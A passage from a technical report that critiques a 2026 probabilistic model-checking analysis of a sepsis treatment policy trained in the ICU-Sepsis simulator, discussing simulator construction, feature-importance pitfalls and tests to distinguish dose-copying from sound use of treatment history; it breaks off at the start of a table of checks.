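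- P=?(◊ imp_fluid) = 1, because every patient starts in state 0;
- P=?(imp_fluid U survived) = 0.3, because only patients who survive directly from state 0 have the label at every step before survival.

A single state with the label is enough to satisfy "eventually", so a probability of 1 doesn't mean that past fluid ranks first at every decision, or even at most of them.

Combining labels gives more specific queries. The platelet study proposes ◊(friday ∧ ¬imp_d), where ∧ means "and" and d is the day of the week. It checks whether the policy can reach a Friday, the last ordering day before the weekend, on which the day of the week is not its most important input. A similar query for sepsis, ◊(low_blood_pressure ∧ imp_fluid), would give the probability that a patient reaches a state with low blood pressure in which the last fluid dose affects the policy's choice more than any other input.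 The result would show whether the policy is sensitive to past treatment at a clinically important moment, but not whether it copies the last dose.

### What "exact" covers

Gross contrasts the exact probabilities from model checking with the statistical estimates from off-policy evaluation. The probabilities are exact in the sense that they are calculated without sampling, although the computer's arithmetic can still introduce errors. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* that Storm computes probabilities to a set precision, by default one in a million.

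The probabilities computed in model checking can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) reports that value iteration, the most widely used algorithm, can give arbitrarily wrong results on some models. The algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly updates every state's probability until the changes become very small. Suppose that at each step a patient stays in the same state with probability 0.9999998, and survives or dies with probability 0.0000001 each. The true survival probability is 0.5, but if the estimate starts at 0, the first update raises it by only one ten-millionth. A program that stops at changes below one millionth would therefore report almost no chance of survival.

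Rounding can also cause errors. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes a case in which Storm gave the right yes-or-no answer only when it used exact fractions. Problems like these are unlikely to matter much for sepsis models, where patients reach an outcome within a limited number of four-hour windows.

Errors in the model are a greater concern, because even a perfect calculation can't correct wrong transition probabilities. Volk and colleagues demonstrate this with a children's board game. Players who use the best strategy and a fair die win with probability 0.63. If the probability of each face can vary between 5/36 and 7/36, the best achievable probability of winning ranges from 0.43 to 0.80. This small uncertainty about the die affected the probability of winning much more than the players' strategy did.

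Model checking can also test whether a conclusion holds when the model is uncertain. If every probability in the toy model could be off by 0.1, the probability of survival would lie between 0.76 and 0.94 under a0, and between 0.21 and 0.45 under a1. The estimate of 0.86 for a0 would be uncertain, but a0 would still be the better action. Storm supports such intervals, but Gross's sepsis analysis used single estimates from the hospital records.

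A model can also be entirely artificial. In a study of bridge maintenance, also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) calculated a 3.5 percent probability of a safety violation under a learned policy. He cautions that he constructed the transition probabilities himself, so the figure is weak evidence about real bridges. The sepsis model is better grounded because its probabilities come from patient records, but its results still describe movements between clusters, not the courses of individual patients.

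### Where treatment history can enter

COOL-MC requires a finite list of actions, so a policy that chooses doses on a continuous scale must have its doses grouped into levels first. The environment must also have the Markov property. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the method to policies that choose actions at random with set probabilities, but still requires the Markov property.

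The policy must be memoryless as well, so the tool can't directly check one that keeps a running summary of the patient's record, like the recurrent networks that Lu and colleagues trained. Treatment history can enter only as a feature of the current state. Gross suggests adding such features, which makes the model larger. Recording which of the 25 treatments was given last for each of the 716 clinical states in ICU-Sepsis would give up to 716 · 25 = 17,900 states, and recording the last two treatments would give up to 447,500. The transition probabilities for all of these states would have to come from the same hospital records, so each estimate would be based on far fewer patients.

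Models with hidden states are harder to check. Volk and colleagues note that no algorithm can solve every such problem, although Storm can often compute upper and lower bounds. The bridge study assumes that inspections reveal each bridge's true condition, partly because the data needed to model inspection errors are rarely available.

The previous fluid dose in ICU-Sepsis is a cluster average, so it may differ from the dose the policy has just given. For example, a policy might give no fluid, but its next input could list a previous dose of several hundred millilitres because the simulated patient has moved to a cluster with that average. The model therefore only loosely reproduces the feedback that makes a copying policy repeat its own doses, and an exact survival probability in ICU-Sepsis can't rule out that kind of failure.

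## What did the 2026 analysis of a sepsis policy find?

Gross trained the policy entirely in the ICU-Sepsis simulator, so the meaning of its reliance on one fluid input depends on how Choudhary and colleagues built that simulator.

### Treatments that clinicians rarely gave

Choudhary and colleagues used the MIMIC-III records of about 17,000 sepsis patients. Their model has 716 states. Three only mark the end of a stay, and the other 713 are clusters of similar four-hour windows. A policy's input is the current cluster's average on 47 features. The reward is 1 if the patient is alive at 90 days.

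In each state, clinicians gave only a few of the 25 treatments often enough to estimate what happens next. Choudhary and colleagues therefore accept a treatment in a state only if clinicians gave it there more than 20 times. The AI Clinician's cut-off was five. If a policy chooses any other treatment, the simulator picks the patient's next state as if the policy had chosen one of the accepted treatments at random.

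Take an invented cluster of 300 windows, none of which involved a vasopressor:

| Fluid level | Windows | Average volume (mL) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | no |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | no |
| 3 | 130 | 300 | yes |
| 4 | 150 | 1,000 | yes |

If a policy withholds fluid in this cluster, the simulated patient does as well as one who gets level 3 or level 4 at random. The simulation therefore can't show whether less fluid would have been better or worse for these patients.

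This rule explains why random treatment scores so well in the simulator:

| Treatment | Survival | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.78 | 9.45 |
| Clinicians' policy, estimated from the records | 0.78 | 9.22 |
| Optimal policy | 0.88 | 10.99 |
| Actual patients in the records | 0.77 | 13.27 |

A random policy in effect chooses among treatments that doctors often gave to similar patients, so it makes few terrible choices.

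The optimal score depends heavily on the cut-off. When Choudhary and colleagues lowered it to five, the best possible survival rose to 0.96 and the average stay under that policy more than doubled, to 24.8 steps. They suspect that the policy relied on rare treatments that had happened to precede good outcomes. Raising the cut-off to 20 reduces this effect but probably doesn't remove it. Suppose three treatments each have a true survival rate of 78 percent, and 21 patients received each one. The treatment with the best record will, on average, show a rate of about 85 percent by chance. Some of the optimal policy's advantage over clinicians may therefore be noise, which a network that imitates the policy will also learn.

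### Limits that apply to every policy

Before training any policy, Gross used the model checker Storm to compute the lowest and highest survival that a policy could achieve, which were 0.633 and 0.8751. Random treatment reaches 0.78, so a policy whose choices had nothing to do with the patient would probably score only about 0.1 below the maximum. A small drop in survival can therefore mean that a policy has lost most of what it learned.

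He also calculated that the probability of surviving without ever entering a state in the top quarter of SOFA scores is between 0.2986 and 0.4667. Under any policy, at least 53 percent of patients pass through a state in the lowest quarter of blood pressure, and at least 44 percent pass through a state with a high SOFA score.

The last two figures include some patients who were already that ill when they arrived, because the "eventually" operator also counts a patient's starting state. Gross presents both figures as deterioration that treatment can't prevent, but the published figures don't separate these patients from those who got worse later.

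### Training on optimal choices only

Storm also produced a policy that maximizes the probability of survival. Gross used behavioural cloning to train a neural network to reproduce that policy's action in each state. The network has four layers of 512 neurons each, and the cloning took 65 passes through the data. He then trained the network further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 25,000 simulated stays.

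During this second stage, a safety mechanism called a shield checked each action the network chose against a list of all the optimal actions for that state. If the action wasn't on the list, the shield replaced it with a random optimal action. The aim was to let the network explore alternatives without ever giving a simulated patient a suboptimal treatment.

With the shield on, however, the network was never trained on the consequences of a bad choice. Every stay followed an optimal course, and differences in reward came from chance. Harmful copying therefore couldn't lower the reward, so if the network had come to rely on past fluid during cloning, the second stage would have done little to correct it.

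The shield must have been off when Gross tested the network's inputs. Otherwise survival would have stayed at 0.8751 whichever input he removed.

### How clinicians' habits could still enter

The expert that the network imitated was a calculated policy, so the network can't have picked up a habit of repeating doses by imitating doctors. Doctors' habits could reach it only through the simulator, which they shaped in three ways:

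- Their frequent choices determined which treatments the simulator accepts in each state.
- The outcomes of their patients determined the transition probabilities, including any bias that arises because sicker patients get more treatment.
- Their treatments helped to define the states, because the features used for clustering include fluid volumes and the SOFA score, which counts vasopressors.

The list of accepted treatments could create a pattern that looks like copying. If clinicians often follow one large volume of fluid with another, a cluster with high past fluid will contain mostly large current doses, like the invented cluster above. Only those doses will pass the cut-off, so the optimal policy has to choose a large dose. A network trained to imitate that policy could learn to predict the correct action very well from past fluid, even though no simulated patient ever benefited from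 the repetition.

The model appears to contain roughly three treatments per state, although Gross writes that he assumes all actions are available in every state. The chain induced by the trained policy, which has one action per state, contains 35,045 transitions. The full model contains 112,821, only 3.2 times as many. If every state had 25 actions, the ratio would have to be much larger. Gross doesn't explain what happens if the network chooses a treatment that the model lacks.

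### The policy's results

The trained policy's survival probability is 0.8751, equal to the calculated maximum. Patients under this policy can still reach all 717 states (the original 716 and a starting state that Gross added to represent the mix of patients on admission). Building only the reachable part of the model therefore left out some transitions but no states.

Gross labelled each state with the treatment that the policy selects there, and calculated how often patients reach some of those treatments:

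| Treatment selected | Share of states | Patients who receive it at some point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | not reported |
| Maximum fluid, no vasopressor | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Fluid level 3, no vasopressor | 14.9% | not reported |
| Maximum fluid and maximum vasopressor | 2.8% | 10.3% |

21.6 percent of all patients survive without the policy ever selecting a treatment for them. A treatment assigned to 2.8 percent of states can reach a tenth of patients because the second column counts each state once, no matter how many patients pass through it.

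These figures describe how aggressively the policy treats, but not how one dose relates to the next. A patient who gets the maximum fluid dose once counts toward the 54.1 percent just as much as a patient who gets it in every window.

Gross measured the importance of each input in two ways. He first removed the inputs one at a time (feature pruning) and recalculated survival. Survival fell most when he removed input_4hourly, which he describes as the total fluid dose from the previous four-hour window. He then used permutation importance to rank the inputs separately in each of the 717 states, and input_4hourly ranked first in 93.4 percent of them (about 670).

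If all 47 inputs were equally useful, each would come first in about 2 percent of states, but input_4hourly comes first far more often. Two methods that work differently also point to the same input. This is good evidence that the policy is sensitive to it, at least in this simulator.

### From sensitivity to a dosing rule

Gross concludes that the policy "may have learned a simple autoregressive dosing heuristic", a rule that bases the next dose on the previous one. He gives the example of continuing or adjusting what the patient was just given. In the discussion, he states without qualification that the policy has learned such a rule. He worries that it would fail where dosing history and the patient's condition no longer go together, as they do by construction in ICU-Sepsis.

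The hedged version fits the evidence better. "Continue or adjust" covers both a policy that repeats a large dose and one that follows a large dose with a small one. A table of recommended doses against previous doses would distinguish the two, but the paper doesn't include one. Gross also didn't re-evaluate the policy in an environment where past fluid doses and the patient's condition are less correlated, so the predicted failure remains a hypothesis.

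The rankings don't fully support his statement that the policy relies "almost entirely" on dosing history. The percentage of states in which an input ranks first doesn't reflect whether it leads by a wide or a narrow margin. The policy also has to choose both a vasopressor dose and a fluid dose. If two clusters have similar values of input_4hourly but different optimal treatments, an optimal policy has to use other inputs to tell them apart. The policy's maximum score therefore suggests that the other inputs still affect its choices. Testing the network with only input_4hourly intact would show how much.

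All these results come from a single trained network. It has roughly 800,000 weights and had to learn the right actions for only 717 states, so many settings of the weights could probably reproduce the same actions. A network from another training run might rely on the inputs in different proportions. The 93.4 percent makes it less likely that the ranking is an accident of one run, but the only way to find out is to train several networks and compare them.

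Gross writes that the results should not guide treatment, and presents the analysis as a demonstration of what his tool can uncover.

### A stronger query than 1.0

The paper also reports a probability of 1.0 that a patient reaches a state where input_4hourly is the most important input. This adds very little to the 93.4 percent, because an average stay under an optimal policy lasts 11 steps. If an input ranked first in only 30 percent of states, and each step were an independent draw from all states, 98 percent of patients would still reach a state where it ranked first during a stay of that length.

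The starting state alone could determine the answer, as in the toy model. Every patient passes through that state, so if the tool also ranks inputs there and input_4hourly comes first, the probability is 1.

A more informative query would ask whether the input stays in first place for the whole stay:

P=?(imp_fluid U (survived ∨ died)),

where imp_fluid marks the states in which input_4hourly ranks first and ∨ means "or". (The starting state would need the label as well, because otherwise the answer would be 0.) With 11 independent steps and a 93.4 percent chance at each, the result would be 0.934¹¹, or about 47 percent. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because patients tend to move between similar states and the exceptions may cluster together.

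Under the same assumptions, the model would also give an expected number of about 0.7 decisions per patient in which some other input ranks first. Unlike the 93.4 percent, this figure would count states more heavily if patients visit them often. If the exceptions were the states with very low blood pressure, the policy would look much more responsive to the patient's condition than the overall percentage suggests.

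### Were the inputs on a common scale?

Importance scores can reflect units of measurement. If a network receives fluid in millilitres and lactate in millimoles per litre, a change from 100 to 600 millilitres alters its input by 500, while a dangerous rise in lactate from 2 to 4 alters it by 2. Unless training makes the weights for fluid much smaller, fluid will have more influence on the output for no medical reason.

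Researchers usually avoid this by converting each feature to a z-score, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Choudhary and colleagues supply the cluster averages in normalized form. Subramanian and Killian's (2020) *sepsis_cohort.py*, a Python translation of the AI Clinician's data code, produces both raw and z-scored versions of the 47 features. Gross doesn't state which form he gave the network, and his labels, such as a SOFA score in the top quarter, work equally well on either scale. The normalized form is more likely because it comes with the simulator.

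Pruning in effect sets an input to zero, so the pruned policy acts as if every patient had received no fluid when the input is in millilitres, or an average amount when it is a z-score. A policy that copies past doses would therefore tend to give too little fluid after pruning in the first case, and moderate doses to everyone in the second. Either change could reduce survival in the simulator.

Units alone probably wouldn't explain the high ranking of input_4hourly, even if the inputs were raw. The script also computes the total fluid given so far and the cumulative fluid balance, both in millilitres. These running totals are often larger than the volume from a single window, so if only units mattered, they should rank above input_4hourly. If the inputs were normalized, units wouldn't explain the ranking at all, and it more likely reflects a close link between input_4hourly and the optimal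 action in the simulator.

### Which four hours does the input cover?

The timing of input_4hourly could change the finding much more than its scale could. Gross describes it as fluid from the window before the decision. For each four-hour window, the *sepsis_cohort.py* script averages the vital signs and laboratory values, adds up the fluid given, and puts both results in the same row of the data. The fluid volume therefore covers the same four hours as the measurements beside it. Whether it comes before the decision, as Gross describes, depends on which action the researchers pair with that row.

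The patient from the beginning of this report received 700, 400 and 100 millilitres in three successive windows. The row for hours 4 to 8 has an input_4hourly of 400. Researchers could pair it with either of two actions:

| Action paired with the row | Fluid in that action | Meaning of input_4hourly |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the next window, hours 8–12 | 100 mL, level 2 | The previous dose |
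| Treatment in the same window, hours 4–8 | 400 mL, level 3 | The dose being chosen |

With the first pairing, Gross's description is correct. With the second, the input already includes the treatment the policy is supposed to choose. Removing input_4hourly alone wouldn't fully fix this, because the running total and fluid balance in the same row include the same 400 millilitres, and the script's SOFA score counts the highest vasopressor dose in the window.

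The published descriptions don't settle which pairing applies. The AI Clinician's methods define a fluid action by the total volume in a four-hour window, which is also what input_4hourly records. Choudhary and colleagues pair the state and action that share a time step, but don't say whether the features for that step come from before the treatment. The script prepares the features, and the transition probabilities are calculated separately. Choudhary and colleagues released their own scripts for that calculation, and Imperial College London points to the AI Clinician's equivalent, a Matlab program that builds the states and actions.

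The second pairing is worth taking seriously because the same problem led Luo and colleagues to remove this volume from their own inputs. Their decision shows that the problem can arise in this kind of data, but not that it arose in ICU-Sepsis.

If the simulator uses the second pairing, a leak of the clinicians' current choices into the input would explain the high importance of input_4hourly. The average volume in the invented cluster of 300 windows, about 630 millilitres, would come from the same doses that determine which treatments the simulator accepts. A high value would therefore indicate that the correct action is probably a large dose. The link would be imperfect, because doses vary within a cluster and the optimal policy need not choose the most common one, but it would be a mistake to call it a rule about past dosing.

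Such a leak would cause a different problem in a hospital, where the dose for the current window doesn't exist until somebody chooses it. A developer who relied on the description "previous four-hour dose" would probably supply the last dose instead. If the network had learned to choose doses close to that input, it would then repeat past treatment, even though the input had contained the current dose during training.

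With the first pairing, the network learned a link between the fluid given in one window and the optimal treatment in the next. That link could reflect how patients respond to fluid, the narrow range of treatments that clinicians gave after large volumes, or how useful the input is for telling clusters apart. The importance scores would be equally high in all three cases.

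## How can copying be told apart from sound use of history?

A high importance score for an input means that the policy's choices change when that input changes, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. A policy that copies past treatment chooses a higher dose when the last dose was higher. Importance scores therefore can't distinguish it from a policy that uses past doses in another way.

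### Two policies with the same score

Suppose a simulator has four states, each with a different fluid dose in the previous window:

| State | Previous dose (mL) | Level of that dose | Best next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 300 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 500 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 900 | 4 | 0 |

A lookup policy takes only the previous dose as input and has learned the best level for each of that dose's four values. It chooses the best level in every state, while the persistence rule, which repeats the previous level, does so only in state C.

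Permutation importance can't distinguish the lookup policy from the persistence rule. Replacing a state's previous dose with that of one of the other three states gives twelve possible replacements across the four states. For each policy, ten of the twelve change the action. No other input affects either policy, so the previous dose ranks first in every state for both.

The lookup policy uses the previous dose to identify the patient's state, and it tends to choose a low dose after a high one. It doesn't copy past treatment, but it could still fail in a hospital where a previous dose of 100 millilitres no longer indicates the condition of patients in state A. It would still choose the maximum dose after seeing 100 millilitres.

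The loss of direction is easy to see in a linear model. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that the average permutation importance of input j in a linear model fitted by least squares is

2βⱼ² Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²,

where βⱼ is the model's coefficient for the input, xᵢⱼ is the input's value for patient i, and x̄ⱼ is its average. Because the formula squares the coefficient, a rule that adds a millilitre to the next dose for every millilitre of the last one is exactly as important as a rule that subtracts a millilitre. An insulin pump that allows for earlier insulin and a policy that copies could therefore get the same score.

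### Shuffling creates impossible patients

Shuffling one input breaks its link with the others, so the model is tested on combinations that never occur. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

They measured the effect in simulated data, where they knew how much each input mattered. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and the other weights ranged from 0 to 1.5. They then trained small neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees, on 2,000 observations. With independent inputs, both methods ranked the inputs correctly. When two of the inputs with a weight of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, both methods ranked them above the other three inputs with that weight, and often above an input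 with a weight of 1.2. Linear models still ranked the inputs correctly.

In another simulation, only one of two correlated inputs affected the outcome. A random forest learned this where it had data, but elsewhere its predictions depended on both inputs. Shuffling moved many cases into the regions without data, which made the irrelevant input look important.

Sepsis inputs are strongly linked in this way. Shuffling the last four-hour volume can produce a patient who received 900 millilitres in the past four hours but only 100 during the whole stay. Gross's network also trained on only about 700 distinct sets of inputs, the cluster averages, so almost every shuffled set differs from those it trained on. The finding that input_4hourly ranks first in 93.4 percent of states therefore depends on outputs that training did little to constrain. This may have inflated the variable's score, but it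 should also have inflated the scores of the two running totals of fluid, which rarely or never ranked first.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, argue that the flaw affects every non-trivial importance measure based on shuffling. One of their remedies shuffles only the part of an input that the other inputs can't predict. For the last fluid dose, it would work as follows:

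1. Rank the patients on each input and convert the ranks to values on a normal curve.
2. Predict the last dose from the other inputs.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among patients and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to millilitres.

The altered doses stay within the range of real doses and fit the rest of the record better. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the altered data follow the same distribution as the original if the dependence between inputs takes the form of a Gaussian copula. They report that their restricted measures identify the important inputs much better than free shuffling does.

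However, this remedy measures only the information that the last dose carries and the other inputs do not. If the other inputs predict the dose with a correlation of 0.95, the part they don't predict has only 31 percent of the original spread. In the four-state example, if the vital signs identify each state, they fully predict the dose. That leaves nothing to shuffle, so the dose's importance falls to zero for both policies, even though the dose is the only input either one uses. A low score from this method is therefore weak evidence that a policy ignores past treatment.

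Another of their measures builds on accumulated local effects plots. The method divides the last dose into narrow intervals and, for the patients whose real dose lies in each interval, compares the model's output at the interval's two ends. Adding up the average differences gives a curve that shows how the recommended dose changes as the last dose rises, while keeping each patient's inputs close to the real data. A curve that climbs by about one millilitre per millilitre indicates copying, while a falling curve indicates that the policy compensates for earlier fluid. Borgonovo and colleagues square the differences to obtain an importance score, which again removes the direction, so the plot is better than the score for detecting copying.

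### Zeros and units

Feature pruning in effect replaces every value of an input with zero. Zero is an ordinary fluid dose, but a living patient cannot have a mean blood pressure of zero. If Gross used unscaled inputs, pruning would have exaggerated the importance of vital signs relative to fluid. If he used z-scores, zero is the average of each input. An unrealistic zero doesn't explain why the fluid dose ranked first in either case.

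Setting an input to zero can have a puzzling effect even when zero is a realistic value. In the platelet study, pruning the amount of the freshest stock made the policy act as if no fresh units had arrived. Shortages became much more likely, although a sensible policy would have ordered more and made them rarer. Gross concludes that the policy relies heavily on this input but doesn't explain why shortages became more likely. One possible explanation is that the model forbids orders that would take the stock above 30 units. In the bridge study, the simulator replaces a forbidden action with the first permitted one on its list. If the platelet simulator does the same, it would replace an order that is too large with no order.

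Units can also distort a ranking of inputs. Gross ranked the bridge policy's inputs by gradient-based saliency, which measures how fast a network's output changes per unit of an input. The policy chose yearly repairs for three bridges over 20 years, with a budget renewed every four years. The last column below multiplies each score by the input's range as a rough correction for units.

| Input | Range | Average saliency | Saliency × range |
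|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0–20 | 2.530 | 50.6 |
| Year within the budget cycle | 0–3 | 2.410 | 7.2 |
| Condition of bridge 1 | 0–9 | 2.089 | 18.8 |
| Remaining budget | 0–10 | 1.457 | 14.6 |
| Condition of bridge 2 | 0–9 | 1.278 | 11.5 |
| Condition of bridge 3 | 0–9 | 0.882 | 7.9 |
| Start flag | 0–1 | 0.636 | 0.6 |

The year within the budget cycle drops from second place to sixth. The start flag changes only once, at the beginning, so it can't explain any difference between later decisions, but its saliency is still a quarter of the highest score.

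### Changing the recorded dose

To find the direction of a dependence, researchers can give the policy the same patient several times with different previous doses and look at the doses it chooses. The results might follow one of these patterns:

| Recorded previous fluid level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen level if the policy copies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Chosen level if it compensates for earlier fluid | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
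| Chosen level if it ignores the dose | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chosen level if it uses the dose to identify a state | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The other records of treatment have to change with the dose. If the previous fluid dose rises from 100 to 900 millilitres, the total fluid given and the fluid balance should each rise by 800 millilitres. If the drug is a vasopressor, the SOFA score has to change too. Otherwise the test creates impossible patient records, as shuffling does, and leaves traces of the old treatment in the input.

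A steadily rising row is good evidence of copying, especially if it appears for many patients. It doesn't show that copying is wrong, because there are sound reasons to keep a vasopressor near its last dose. The test also describes only the policy's rule, since a real patient who had received another 800 millilitres would probably have different vital signs.

Gross tested the bridge policy in this way to find out whether it neglected repairs towards the end of the 20 years, when a later failure would no longer affect its reward. He fed it a false year that was always in the last budget cycle and recalculated the probability that a bridge would fail, which rose from 3.55 to 7.54 percent. This is more informative than an importance score because the suspected neglect implied that the probability would rise.

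The false years were also well chosen, because Gross replaced each year with the one at the same position in the last budget cycle, so the two time inputs still agreed. In a related test, he fixed the position in the cycle but kept the true year, so the two inputs contradicted each other in most years. The probability of using up the budget then ranged from 0.14 to 4.9 in a million, depending on the position. Gross takes this as evidence that the policy responds to the cycle, but some of the variation may come from the contradictory inputs.

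The same technique, called feature remapping, could set the previous fluid dose to a high value in every state the sepsis policy receives. Without remapping, 54.1 percent of patients receive maximum fluid without a vasopressor at some point. With it, the policy should give maximum fluid to more patients if it copies past doses and to fewer if it compensates for them. Gross lists remapping among his tool's capabilities and suggests using it to simulate missing or imprecise laboratory values, but he did not apply it to the sepsis policy.

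### Making the patient worse

The reverse test keeps the treatment history fixed and changes the patient's condition. A researcher might lower the mean blood pressure in steps from 75 to 45 while raising lactate from 1.5 to 8, and record when the chosen vasopressor dose changes. If the dose stays at its last level until the readings become extreme, the policy is giving too much weight to past treatment.

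A test for copying should change the vital-sign readings together. In the earlier example with two doses and two vital signs, the best predictor departs from the last dose only if both signs indicate the other dose. A researcher who changed one sign at a time would wrongly conclude that the policy used neither.

This test works best where the right response is clear. Falling blood pressure is usually a reason to give more vasopressor, but the right response is less clear for fluid, because a worsening patient with fluid in the lungs may need less. If a patient is already on the highest dose, the test should use improved readings instead of worse ones, since the policy can't raise the dose. A policy that passes may still be responding to the wrong feature, such as the SOFA score alone.

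Restricting an importance ranking to the most serious states can help decide which patients to test. Gross ranked the bridge policy's inputs separately for states in which one bridge was in poor condition and the other two were not. The condition of bridge 1 ranked first both when bridge 1 was in poor condition and when bridge 2 was. When bridge 3 was in poor condition, the two time inputs ranked highest and the condition of bridge 3 ranked sixth. A similar ranking for sepsis could show whether blood pressure has more influence on the policy when it is dangerously low. The ranking would still need to be followed by a direct test, since it does not show the direction of an input's effect and has the same problem with units.

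### Coarsening the recorded dose

Feature lumping replaces an input's exact values with a few representative ones. When Gross reduced the ten possible conditions of bridge 1 to three, the calculated risk of failure went from 3.547 to 3.542 percent. The policy therefore needed only a rough indication of that bridge's condition, although this input had ranked above the conditions of the other two bridges.

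Lumping, which replaces each previous dose with a typical dose for its level, could help tell the lookup policy from the persistence rule. The persistence rule uses only the level, so its choices would stay the same. But the lookup policy could no longer distinguish state B from state C, whose previous doses were 300 and 500 millilitres. It would choose the same treatment for both, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

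For the sepsis policy, a large fall in survival after lumping doses would suggest that the network uses exact doses to tell clusters apart. If survival hardly changed, the policy could be copying, but it could also be following a sound rule that needs only the dose level. Repeating the test with different representative doses would help rule out the possibility that the result came from an odd response to one value.

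### Looking only at change points

Researchers can also use hospital records to compare the learned policy with the persistence rule, counting how often each matches the clinician's dose in all windows and then only at change points. A policy that copies does well overall and badly at change points, like the best predictor in the example with two doses and one vital sign.

The scoring has to be strict. The patient in the first table of this report received fluid levels 4, 3 and 2. The persistence rule predicts 4 and 3 for the last two windows and is wrong both times. A score that allows an error of one level would count both predictions as correct.

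Accuracy in the other windows also matters, because a policy that changes doses needlessly can do well at change points by luck. A policy that makes the same change as the clinician but one window earlier is marked wrong in that window, even if the earlier change would have been better for the patient. Very high accuracy at change points can be a warning sign that the policy's input already contains the current dose, which would make every change easy to predict.

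This comparison can't show whether the sepsis policy copies past treatment or makes sound use of it inside its own simulator. The policy reaches the highest possible survival, so it must choose an optimal treatment in nearly every state that affects survival. A network that performed equally well without using past doses would make the same choices or equally good ones. If the optimal treatment usually differs from the previous fluid level, the sepsis policy can't be following the persistence rule in the simulator. If the two usually match, only tests with altered inputs or an altered model can show how the network makes its choices.

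### A driving benchmark with new destinations

Zhou and colleagues deliberately created change points in their driving benchmark. They started with 3,888 recorded scenes in which the car was moving, then expanded the set to about 9,100 by adding new destinations without changing the car's past motion.

Their main planner learned by imitation. It predicts six possible paths and normally follows the most probable one. They compared it with a planner that combined imitation and reinforcement learning:

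| Planner | Original scenes completed | New set completed | New set: collisions | New set: left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, most probable path | 51.0% | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% |
| Imitation, path nearest the destination | not reported | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 58.0% | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% |

The imitation planner's fall from 51 to 20.6 percent is weaker evidence of copying than it appears, because the planner chooses the most probable path without using the destination. If the new set includes all the original scenes, they make up 43 percent of it. A planner that completed 51 percent of those and never reached a new destination would score 21.8 percent. Even a planner that interpreted the road perfectly would do much worse on the new set if it had no information about the destination.

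Zhou and colleagues call that comparison unfair, so they also let the planner follow whichever of its six paths ended nearest the destination. Completion rose to 30.8 percent, still far below the combined planner's rate. The combined planner received the destination as an input. Zhou and colleagues attribute its advantage to better adaptability, though its access to the destination during training may explain part of it.

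The combined planner, which they also describe as safer, collided more often and left the road three times as often as the imitation planner that followed the nearest path. This may be partly because the imitation planner got stuck in 44.7 percent of the new scenes, against 1.3 percent for the combined planner, and a stuck car has fewer chances to crash. Even so, these results don't support calling the combined planner safer.

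A treatment benchmark could have the same flaw. If researchers change what a patient needs without changing any of the policy's inputs, even an ideal policy will appear to ignore the patient's condition.

### Retraining without the dose

Hooker and Mentch recommend removing an input and retraining the model, so that it never has to respond to impossible combinations of inputs. If the retrained policy does better when its own actions shape what happens next, the input was harmful, as De Haan and colleagues found when they removed the previous action from some of their imitators. If the retrained policy does worse, the input carried useful information. For example, the sepsis policies that Lu and colleagues trained without past doses recommended far more treatment.

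Retraining without the dose doesn't show how the original policy used it, since the new network may work differently. In ICU-Sepsis, the other 46 inputs almost certainly distinguish the clusters, so a network without input_4hourly would probably reach the maximum survival again. That would show that a policy doesn't need the input to do well in the simulator, but not that relying on it does harm. Researchers would also have to train several networks with the input and several without it, because a difference between two networks could be due to chance.

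Removing a past action from a policy's inputs can make the policy look independent of that action when another input still carries the same information. In the platelet study, removing the input for pending orders had no effect on the probability of a shortage or of a full store, but the input for the freshest stock still included the last order. Similarly, the SOFA score could reveal the last vasopressor dose even after the dose itself is removed.

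### Changing how doses and condition go together

None of the tests so far shows whether a policy's dependence on past treatment is spurious, because that would require knowing what would change in another hospital. Probabilistic model checking can calculate the effect of such a change if researchers can describe the change in the model.

A fair test for copying keeps the dose records accurate and changes the routine by which patients receive their doses. Falsifying the records is not enough, because a drop in survival would show only that the policy relies on the history. A well-designed insulin pump also relies on history, and it would do harm if its record of earlier doses were wrong.

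One way is to have each state in the simulator include the last treatment given, so that two patients in the same condition can have different histories. Researchers could then make every simulated patient arrive having already received a large volume of fluid, without changing how a patient with a given condition and history responds to treatment. They would recalculate both survival under the policy and the highest survival any policy could achieve, because the new patients might do better or worse under any policy. The policy should stay close to the new maximum if its dependence on past treatment reflects how fluid acts on the body, but fall further below the maximum if it reflects the old hospital's routine, as the copier did in the earlier example with two actions.

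This extended simulator would also feed the policy its own previous doses instead of cluster averages. Researchers could force one unusually high dose and then track the doses the policy chooses. A policy that copies would tend to stay at the forced level, while one that follows the patient's condition should return to its usual dose once the effect of the extra treatment has worn off.

The weakness of these tests is the model. Researchers would estimate its probabilities from hospital records, which contain few patients with unusual combinations of condition and history. They also have to guess how another hospital's routine differs, and a policy may pass because they left out a difference that would have made it fail.

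Gross also applied the action replacement from the platelet study to the bridge policy. Replacing all minor repairs with major ones raised the probability of using up the budget from 1.2 to 22 per million. These experiments show how much an action affects the outcome, but not why the policy chose it. They would reveal little about copying in ICU-Sepsis, where no replacement can improve a policy that already reaches the maximum.

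### Checks for the sepsis policy

For the policy that Gross trained, researchers could work from the cheapest check to the most demanding:

| Check | Result consistent with copying | Other results and what they would show |
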